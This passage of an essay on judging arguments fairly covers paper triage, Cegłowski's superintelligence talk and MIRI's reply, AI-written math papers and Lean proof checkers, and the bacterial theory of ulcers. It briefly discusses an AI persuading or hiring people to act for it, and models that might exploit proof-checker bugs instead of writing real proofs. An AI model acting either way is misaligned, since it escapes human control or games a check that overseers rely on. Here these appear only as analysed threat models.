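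This conflicts with the rule Carlsmith uses, that your confidence today must equal the average confidence you expect to have later. Dorst thinks the rule fails when it is unclear how to read your evidence. For instance, in 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. Most students at Oxford accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that most at Harvard rejected, so Cohen could have predicted his future opinion from his choice of university. Many researchers could likewise have predicted their later opinions from their choice of first laboratory.

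Both defences allow you to search unevenly, but you still have to account for it. Suppose each side has ten studies, five of them seriously flawed. You examine the unwelcome studies closely and catch four of the five flawed ones. You skim the welcome studies and catch only one. That leaves nine welcome studies and six unwelcome ones, so your side seems to have more support, although each side has five sound studies. You were right to reject the flawed studies you caught, but it would be a mistake to trust the nine as if you had checked them as carefully as the six.

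A record of how often you miss things also removes much of Dorst's drift. If half the puzzles have solutions and you know you miss half of those, each failure to find a solution should lower your confidence that one exists from 50% to 33%, and your average confidence across all the puzzles will stay at 50%. Neither philosopher's argument helps someone who rejects a paper without finding a flaw in it, or who counts a suspicion as a flaw.

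### Cegłowski's talk on superintelligence

*Superintelligence* (2016), subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", is a good case to practise on. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave this talk in Zagreb and published it on his site, Idle Words. He was answering Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine able to improve itself could quickly become far more intelligent than people and destroy them in pursuit of some other goal. Boing Boing recently presented the talk to new readers in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

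Cegłowski borrows directly from Alexander. When he used to drive home through Vermont at night listening to a radio show about conspiracy theories, he sometimes had to pull over under a streetlight, convinced a UFO was about to abduct him. He decided he was very easy to persuade, and AI scenarios give him the same feeling. This is a good reason for him to keep whatever opinion he had before hearing them. He then gives eleven arguments against Bostrom's case and eleven more about the people who believe it and what the belief does to them.

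*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the AI alignment research institute MIRI, offers a way to sort reasons for dismissing a claim. A useful argument against a claim should work better if the claim is false than if it is true. You can mock a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as one who says it's 5, but only the second clown's claim leads to a contradiction. The table sorts some of Cegłowski's reasons by what you would expect to see if the danger were real.

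| Cegłowski's reason | If the danger were real | What the reason bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Believers talk about the fate of trillions of beings | They would talk the same way | Almost nothing |
| The belief promises immortality and a godlike being, as a religion does | It would promise the same things | Why people might believe it without good evidence |
| Enthusiasts give more credit to outlandish ideas | They might do the same | How far to trust their shared opinion |
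| Believers want to collect everyone's data and gain power | They might want the same | Whether the belief does harm |
| AI improves through more data, not by redesigning itself | AI would start to speed up AI research | Whether the danger is real |
| Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a carrier | Very capable AI could get people to do things | Whether the danger is real |
| Intelligent creatures need years of experience to develop | AI could learn much faster than people | Whether the danger is real |

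The first four reasons have some value. If a story appeals to religious feelings, many people will believe it even if it's false, so the number of believers is weak evidence that it's true. This removes a reason to believe the story without giving you a reason to disbelieve it. The long record of failed predictions of the end of the world also justifies a low prior, which you should count only once. And if you count who believes something as evidence, you have to count it on both sides. MIRI points out that by 2017 the people who took the risk seriously included prominent AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who don't fit the picture of a cult.

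The last three reasons are better because events can count against them, and some have, whereas a listener who accepted the talk because believers seem like a cult has had nothing to check. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic is the kind of evidence the "more data" argument implied we wouldn't see. MIRI replied to the cat argument that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone, and that people are easier to persuade than cats. The experiments in which AI out-argued champion debaters support this reply. MIRI also noted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, was about two years old at the time, while Lee was 33. A listener who accepted the talk for these three reasons should now be more worried than in 2016, though none of this shows that AI will kill anyone.

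Cegłowski argues that we can't even build a secure webcam, so we have no hope of building a perfectly safe superintelligence. If so, that is a reason to be more afraid of anyone who tries, which weakens his case for dismissing the risk. He also relies on the same judgement he has just told us not to trust. Anyone as easy to persuade as he is has reason to be wary of finding his joke about the cat convincing.

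### When a believer dismisses sceptics

The same sorting works on someone who worries about AI and dismisses everyone who doesn't. They might say that sceptics can't face the truth, that many of them work for AI companies, and that people always assume the future will be normal. These claims could be just as true if the sceptics were right. An employee of an AI company has a motive to play down the risk whether or not it is serious, so you can discount their reassurance, but it shouldn't make you more worried.

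Another common complaint is that sceptics haven't studied the arguments. This complaint is better because it can be tested. If it's right, sceptics who study the arguments should change their minds. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project studied them and hardly changed their minds.

Believers also cite pioneers whom people wrongly doubted. MIRI mentions the Wright brothers and Norman Borlaug, the crop scientist. If Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, people could have dismissed him because almost nobody in history had done so. MIRI thinks missing every such "first" is a fatal flaw when experiments are expensive. But someone who bet against every would-be aviator before 1903 would have lost only once, and the argument for taking Borlaug seriously would apply equally to any crank with the same ambition. People doubted other aviators too, but the Wrights stood out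 because they had tested wings in a wind tunnel.

### Four checks

Asking yourself whether you are being fair isn't enough, because people often rate themselves as less prone to common biases than others (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022, *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*). These four checks start with the quickest, and the later ones rely less on your own impression.

The first test is to imagine that the same method had reached the opposite conclusion. Alexander says that if he had known nothing about probability, he would have tested a Bayesian argument for the truth of the Gospels by seeing whether it worked equally well for Mormonism. This test has experimental support. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death-penalty experiment and told some students to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite.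 These students judged the two studies about equally, while students told only to be fair and unbiased did not.

The check fails if you imagine yourself being stricter than you really would be. It can also make you feel guilty about a justified difference in standards, since you should need stronger evidence to believe in precognition than to believe it doesn't exist. The check should therefore cover only the method. For example, whether thirty participants are too few doesn't depend on whether you like the result.

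The next step is to write down what would change your mind before you see it. MIRI's reply lists five beliefs and says that giving up any of them would make its author much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One is that AI systems could improve themselves in a feedback loop, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. Such a list is a good start, but you also need to say what you would have to observe to give up each belief. If the Science Czar had written "p < 0.01 will convince me" before the second study, he would have had to accept the result or admit that he had changed the rules.

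This check fails if you ask for something that will never happen, such as a thirty-year randomised trial of red meat, or word your demands so vaguely that nothing qualifies. It helps to include at least one thing you could learn within a year, and to show the list to someone who disagrees with you, since they will notice an impossible demand faster than you will.

If a paper matters enough to take up a colleague's time, you can ask them to hide the result by removing the title, abstract and conclusion and renaming the groups "diet A" and "diet B". You then write down how good the methods are and how much a result in either direction should move you, before finding out which diet did better. This fails if you recognise the study, which is likely in a small field. It works badly for theoretical arguments because the reasoning usually reveals the conclusion, although a colleague can show you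 one step at a time. Hiding the result also hides how implausible the claim is, so you have to take that into account at the end. A reader who tried this with Bem's 2011 paper on precognition might well have approved the methods, and would then have had to admit that they rejected precognition because of their prior, not his sample size.

The last check covers your habits across papers. It starts with a list of the last ten papers you accepted and the last ten you rejected, with your reasons. Suppose that eight of the ten you accepted agreed with you and eight of the ten you rejected didn't. This could happen without bias, because if your view is right, the papers that support it will tend to be better. You can test for bias by applying each reason for rejection to the papers you accepted. If you rejected six for having fewer than 100 participants, and five of the ten you accepted were just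 as small, sample size wasn't your real reason. To be consistent, you would have to drop the five or reconsider the six.

Twenty papers are too few to reveal a slight bias, and if you write the lists from memory, you will probably forget the awkward cases. You can avoid forgetting them by using the record you keep to estimate your own likelihood ratio. For this check, the record should also include the papers you decided not to open, and why. If you skip unwelcome papers unless they look weak, you can judge the ones you read fairly and still end up believing what you wanted to.

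## Decide when to reopen the question and who should keep it open

Fair reasons for setting a paper aside can go out of date. Triage works because certain signs that are quick to check usually go with bad arguments, and that depends on who writes the arguments and what tools they have. When either changes, you have to estimate again how well the signs work. You may not notice the change, because you don't read the papers your rule rejects. Mathematics is a good place to see this happen, because mathematicians usually find out eventually whether a proof was right.

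### Ten signs of a wrong proof

In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how to decide within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. If he was too strict, people would remember him as the reactionary who missed a genius, but if he was too lenient, he would spend his life proofreading cranks' work. He had just declined to read a preprint that claimed a fast way to tell whether two networks have the same structure. Three people told him it looked good, but it had a bug and its author retracted it.

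Some of his signs suggest that the authors are outsiders. They don't typeset their papers in TeX, as nearly all mathematicians do. They ignore earlier work, explain at length what every specialist knows, or dwell on the result's practical and philosophical importance.

The other signs concern the mathematics more directly. The authors misunderstand the question, or contradict a known impossibility result without mentioning it. Their approach would also prove something much stronger that may be false. They announce a proof in the abstract but end with phrases like "seems to work". They start manipulating formulas without any new idea. Finally, their techniques may seem too weak for the problem. Aaronson finds this last sign the hardest to apply but often the decisive one. If a friend blindfolds you in Boston, drives you around for twenty minutes and says you are in Beijing, you are probably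 in Chinatown, whatever the street signs look like, because a twenty-minute drive can't reach Beijing.

TeX was a useful sign that a proof was correct because people who learned to prove theorems usually learned TeX along the way. Aaronson estimated, perhaps not very seriously, that rejecting papers not typeset in TeX would alone catch at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. Suppose that this test also rejects 2% of correct ones, and that 1% of claimed breakthroughs are correct (both figures are invented). A paper typeset in TeX then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.40, or about 2.5, and its chance of being correct rises to 2.4%. Once everyone's software produces TeX, the ratio is 1 and passing the test is no longer evidence that a paper is correct.

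The mathematical signs should stay useful longer, because a proof that contradicts a known theorem is wrong no matter who or what wrote it. But they take expertise to apply. One of Aaronson's readers thought that a famous and correct paper on a fast method for recognising prime numbers failed three of the tests. Aaronson disagreed, because he saw a big new idea in the paper and a reason why nobody had tried it before. A layperson can't make that judgment and so has to rely on the signs that are easiest to fake, such as typesetting.

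### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

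One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that computers can't efficiently improve on the best known approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for most of her career. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it used earlier work without discussing the impossibility results that seemed to stand in the way. A reader who applied the 2008 list might well have stopped there, even though the paper came with a computer-checked proof.

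Other manuscripts had a flaw that none of the ten signs would reveal. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had computer-checkable code.

About 45% of the manuscripts did have such code, and it has so far been a much better sign of correctness than anything in the writing. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by late November nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a certificate from the proof checker Lean, while several results without one had failed. OpenAI itself had warned that some of the unformalized results "could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

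The roughly 4,000 attempts matter less here than twenty attempts would in nutrition science. A valid proof doesn't become weaker because the model failed on other problems. But selection still affects the unchecked papers. Suppose a model produces 300 correct proofs and 2,000 wrong ones, and its makers catch 98% of the wrong ones. The 40 that get through are about 12% of what they publish, and these are the ones whose errors are hardest to see. (These numbers are invented.)

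### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If the code compiles without gaps or extra assumptions and states the right theorem, you can accept the theorem without understanding the proof. A reader like Nina, who can barely tell sound arguments from unsound ones, can then rely on the result as much as an expert can.

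Someone still has to check that the code states the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In that version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would probably notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will then accept the proof.

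An expert can check a short statement at a glance, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. The theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, a kind of building block in algebra, needs about 5,600 lines in one recent version, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38, or 13%, have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its code states only a corollary of that result. OpenAI hadn't said otherwise. So a reader who treats "comes with Lean code" as "proved" will sometimes rely on a claim that no computer has checked.

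A checked proof also doesn't show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system can change an argument's meaning while translating it into Lean, and the result may still compile. They show that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't match the written one. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, also find most of that written proof incomprehensible, but see little doubt that the solution is correct. These views are compatible, since the Lean proof is enough for someone who needs only the theorem, while anyone who wants to reuse the method has to find out what it is.

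The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, it accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that an outdated copy of an independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. A third checker had the same flaw as the kernel because it reused the kernel's handling of the relevant definitions. Checkers protect you much less when they share code, just as nine experiments that share a flaw are little better than one.

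Lean's developers had trusted this arrangement for years, but they changed it when AI models became very good at finding such errors. People worried that a model might exploit an error instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen a model try this unless someone told it to. He still built a new checker, with a proof that it accepts only valid proofs, and mathematicians used it in November on the 17.4 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann hypothesis. Lean now ships with four extra checkers, although de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, warns that even the verified one could be affected by bugs in the software that runs it.

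In contested fields, a checker's main limitation is that it can't evaluate premises, such as the assumption that trained AI systems resemble the agents in the power-seeking theorems. It is even less useful in the dispute over red meat, which is about data.

### Polished writing as a sign of quality

Most fields have no proof checker, so readers rely on other quick signs of quality, and good writing is one of the most common. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) tested whether good writing is still a useful sign. They studied more than two million preprints posted on three large sites between 2018 and mid-2024, and used the wording of the abstracts to estimate which authors had started writing with AI. After they started, these authors posted about a third more papers on the site used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer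 scientists, and over 50% more on the sites for biology and social science.

Papers with more complex writing were more likely to end up in a journal if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they did. Someone who still treated sophisticated prose as a sign of quality would have misjudged the papers with signs of AI help.

Publication is only a rough measure of quality, and referees may simply dislike prose that sounds like AI. The method for detecting AI help also makes mistakes. But the direction of the result is what you would expect when a skill that used to take years becomes available to everyone. The study also found that AI seems to help researchers who aren't native English speakers. Readers who used to dismiss these researchers for clumsy English were also making a mistake.

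A change in the supply of papers can weaken a rule in two ways, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 good papers and 300 weak ones appear each year, and that 80% of the good ones and 30% of the weak ones are well written. Then 80 of the 170 well-written papers are good, or 47%. A few years later there are 600 weak papers, and AI has raised the well-written shares to 95% and 90%. Now 95 of the 635 well-written papers are good, or 15%. Most of the drop comes from the fall in the likelihood ratio for good writing, from 2.7 to about 1.06, but the additional weak papers would have lowered the percentage even if that ratio had not changed.

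You can test the rule by checking some of the papers it would reject. If you skip 95 papers out of 100, you can pick five of the 95 at random each year and read them properly, or ask a specialist about them. If one is important, your rule may be too strict. Five papers are too few to confirm that the rule is good, but they can reveal that it has started rejecting many important papers.

### When to reopen a question

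New arguments will keep arriving, so it also helps to decide beforehand which events would justify reopening the question.

*A new kind of data* can justify reopening the question because existing studies often share the same possible flaws. For example, a trial that controls what people eat can rule out that the usual food questionnaires are wrong, which another study using those questionnaires can't do.

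*A successful risky prediction* is one that came true when, on the rival view, it would probably have failed. If an outcome has a 90% chance on your opponents' view and a 10% chance on yours, seeing it happen should multiply the odds that they are right by nine. They must have made the prediction beforehand, since nearly any theory can explain a known result.

Experts changing sides is good evidence if you chose the experts in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptical specialist has a 20% chance of changing sides over ten years if the sceptics are wrong and a 4% chance if they are right. If a specialist you named beforehand changes sides, the likelihood ratio is 5. But if you watch fifty of them and hear only that at least one has changed sides, the ratio is about 1.15, because there is an 87% chance of that even if the sceptics are right. You should also count the people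 who moved in the other direction.

*Higher stakes* can make a claim worth your time, even though they don't make it more likely to be true. Nina gave a 10% chance to the paper that said her method couldn't succeed. She had no reason to read it when abandoning her project would save 400 hours if the paper was right and waste 200 if it was wrong. Suppose the project grows, and abandoning it would now save 1,800 hours if the paper is right. She should then abandon it if she is more than 10% confident in the paper. Her confidence should rise to 11% if the paper convinces her and fall to 7% if it doesn't. Reading can now change her decision, so it is worth up to 18 hours, even though she is no better at judging papers than before.

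Another clever argument of a familiar kind isn't on the list of reasons to reopen the question. As with the arguments Fantl discusses, you should already have allowed for it when you formed your opinion. AI makes such arguments even less informative, since the persuasion experiments showed that a model can generate a good argument for almost anything. If you reopen the question for every new paper, the side that publishes the most will get more chances to persuade you when your judgment is poor.

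An argument of the old kind can still cause one of the other events. If it convinces the specialist you named in advance, for instance, you should take that seriously. The rule also doesn't let you ignore a serious error in a study you rely on. Some triggers are measurements rather than arguments, such as the estimate of AI research speed that changed forecasts in November 2026.

### How the bacterial theory of ulcers won

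The history of stomach ulcer treatment illustrates most of these triggers and shows what happens when an entire field stops looking. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers mainly on stomach acid. Some researchers had seen bacteria in human stomachs, but in 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found none. Most specialists concluded that bacteria couldn't live in so much acid. A few years later, a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics but couldn't interest the medical journals.

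Palmer had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, and examining more patients with the same stain couldn't correct for that. If the method had even a 20% chance of missing bacteria that were present, his result could lower the odds of the bacterial theory by at most a factor of five. His colleagues treated it as nearly conclusive.

In 1979, the Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed curved bacteria in stomach tissue and used a silver stain to see them more clearly. He and another doctor, Barry Marshall, then studied 100 patients and found the bacteria in all 13 who had ulcers of the duodenum, just below the stomach. This new kind of data should have reopened the question of what causes ulcers, but it didn't settle the question, because the bacteria might have moved into tissue that was already damaged, and many people who carry them never get ulcers.

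Marshall's best-known experiment didn't settle the question either. In 1984 he drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach. This showed that they could infect a healthy person, but he didn't get an ulcer.

A riskier prediction was that ulcers would stop coming back if doctors killed the bacteria. Acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers, but the ulcers usually returned. In a trial of 100 patients that Marshall and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of the patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who had got rid of them. Patients were randomly assigned to different drugs, but not to keeping or losing the bacteria, so the comparison wasn't perfect. Other groups found similar results, and in 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carry the bacteria.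 Warren and Marshall won the Nobel prize in 2005.

A doctor who kept prescribing acid drugs in 1984 and changed after the trials was behaving reasonably, though people often tell this story to show that experts are closed-minded. The worse failure came in the quarter-century after 1954, when hardly anyone was looking. Individual doctors had good reason to trust Palmer and get on with treating patients, but because nearly every researcher trusted him too, almost nobody was left to discover the mistake.

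### Why temporary disagreement can help a field

Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) uses the ulcer case to introduce a computer model of this problem. Each simulated scientist uses whichever of two methods seems better so far, sees some colleagues' results, and updates correctly. If everyone sees everyone's results, the community agrees sooner but is more likely to agree on the worse method. A few unlucky results can persuade everyone to drop the better method, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake.

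A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows the same thing. An old treatment cures 50% of patients. Five clinics each try a new one on ten patients and give it up for good if fewer than half recover. They can decide separately, or combine their results and make one decision based on all 50 patients.

| | The clinics combine their results | The clinics decide separately |
|---|---|---|
| The new treatment cures 60%, but all five give it up | 6% | 0.01% |
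| The new treatment cures 40%, but at least one keeps it | 10% | 90% |

Each clinic makes a better decision when the clinics combine their results, since a clinic on its own gives up the better treatment 17% of the time. But when the combined results are misleading, they mislead every clinic at once. If the clinics decide separately, at least one nearly always keeps using the better treatment, but some also keep using the worse one. The clinics should therefore decide separately only for a time, and eventually compare their results and agree.

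Zollman found two ways to keep diversity going long enough. Scientists can see fewer of one another's results, or they can start out with stronger opinions that take more evidence to change. Either helps, but combining them can do harm because scientists may keep disagreeing long after they have enough evidence to stop.

Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor (2024), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, find a similar benefit from a reasoning error. The less likely a result seems to their simulated scientists, the more often they ignore it. Moderate bias of this kind often makes the group more accurate because it stops people from abandoning a good method too soon, but stronger bias makes the group do worse.

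This doesn't excuse motivated dismissal. The biased scientists in the model help because they keep testing their preferred method and everyone can see what they find. Someone who dismisses unwelcome papers and tests nothing gives the field no new data. The benefit also goes to the group, so it doesn't make a biased person's own opinion more trustworthy.

These results depend heavily on the details of the models. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limiting communication helps only when the question is hard, for instance because there are few scientists, their studies are small and the two methods are almost equally good. If the clinics have 100 patients each instead of ten, the chance that their combined results would lead them to reject the better treatment falls from 6% to a few in a million, so there is hardly any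 reason to stop them from sharing results. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (2020), Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed several of Zollman's assumptions, including how scientists interact and choose what to work on. The effect of communication then varied strikingly across conditions.

Contested fields often have small studies and small effects, so Zollman's warning may well apply to them. But his simulated scientists report every result honestly, which real scientists don't always do. A nutrition researcher shouldn't stop sharing data because of a simulation. The safer conclusion is that a field shouldn't let one result, or one shared method, end all work on a rival idea.

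### Who should keep listening

Not everyone in a field needs to read every unorthodox paper. If 1,000 researchers each spend ten hours on one, that takes 10,000 hours, and most of them will be judging work outside their speciality. Five specialists could instead spend 40 hours each, for a total of 200.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each specialist recognises a sound argument 70% of the time and wrongly endorses an unsound one 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of the five will endorse a sound argument 97% of the time and an unsound one about 2% of the time. Endorsement by at least two specialists therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 43, compared with 14 for endorsement by a single specialist. Everyone else can then set the paper aside and agree to change their minds if at least two of the five endorse it.

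The arrangement works much less well if the five share a blind spot, as people who trained in the same laboratory may. The group should therefore include people with different methods and at least one person who leans toward the unpopular view. They also need to publish their negative verdicts, or nobody will know whether they looked. The best listeners are people who can run the experiment that an argument calls for. They can test the idea without believing it, and they can set a deadline, then report what they found and move on unless there is a reason to continue.

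If you work on the question yourself, you will usually have to keep listening to new arguments. You can defer to specialists about ancient Egypt or red meat, but if every specialist defers to the others, nobody checks the arguments. When someone asks what to believe, you can still report the field's average opinion, even if you spend your working hours on an idea you think is probably wrong.

Fields also have to revise this division of labour when the supply of arguments changes. FOCS, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, is surveying researchers about how it should adapt to AI that proves theorems better than people do. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects to mathematicians who ask only what will happen to their subject, as though they were spectators. They can decide which results deserve their limited attention, and a field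 with no proof checker has even more reason to choose deliberately. In 1954, for example, a few laboratories could have repeated Palmer's search with a different stain while everyone else went on treating acid.
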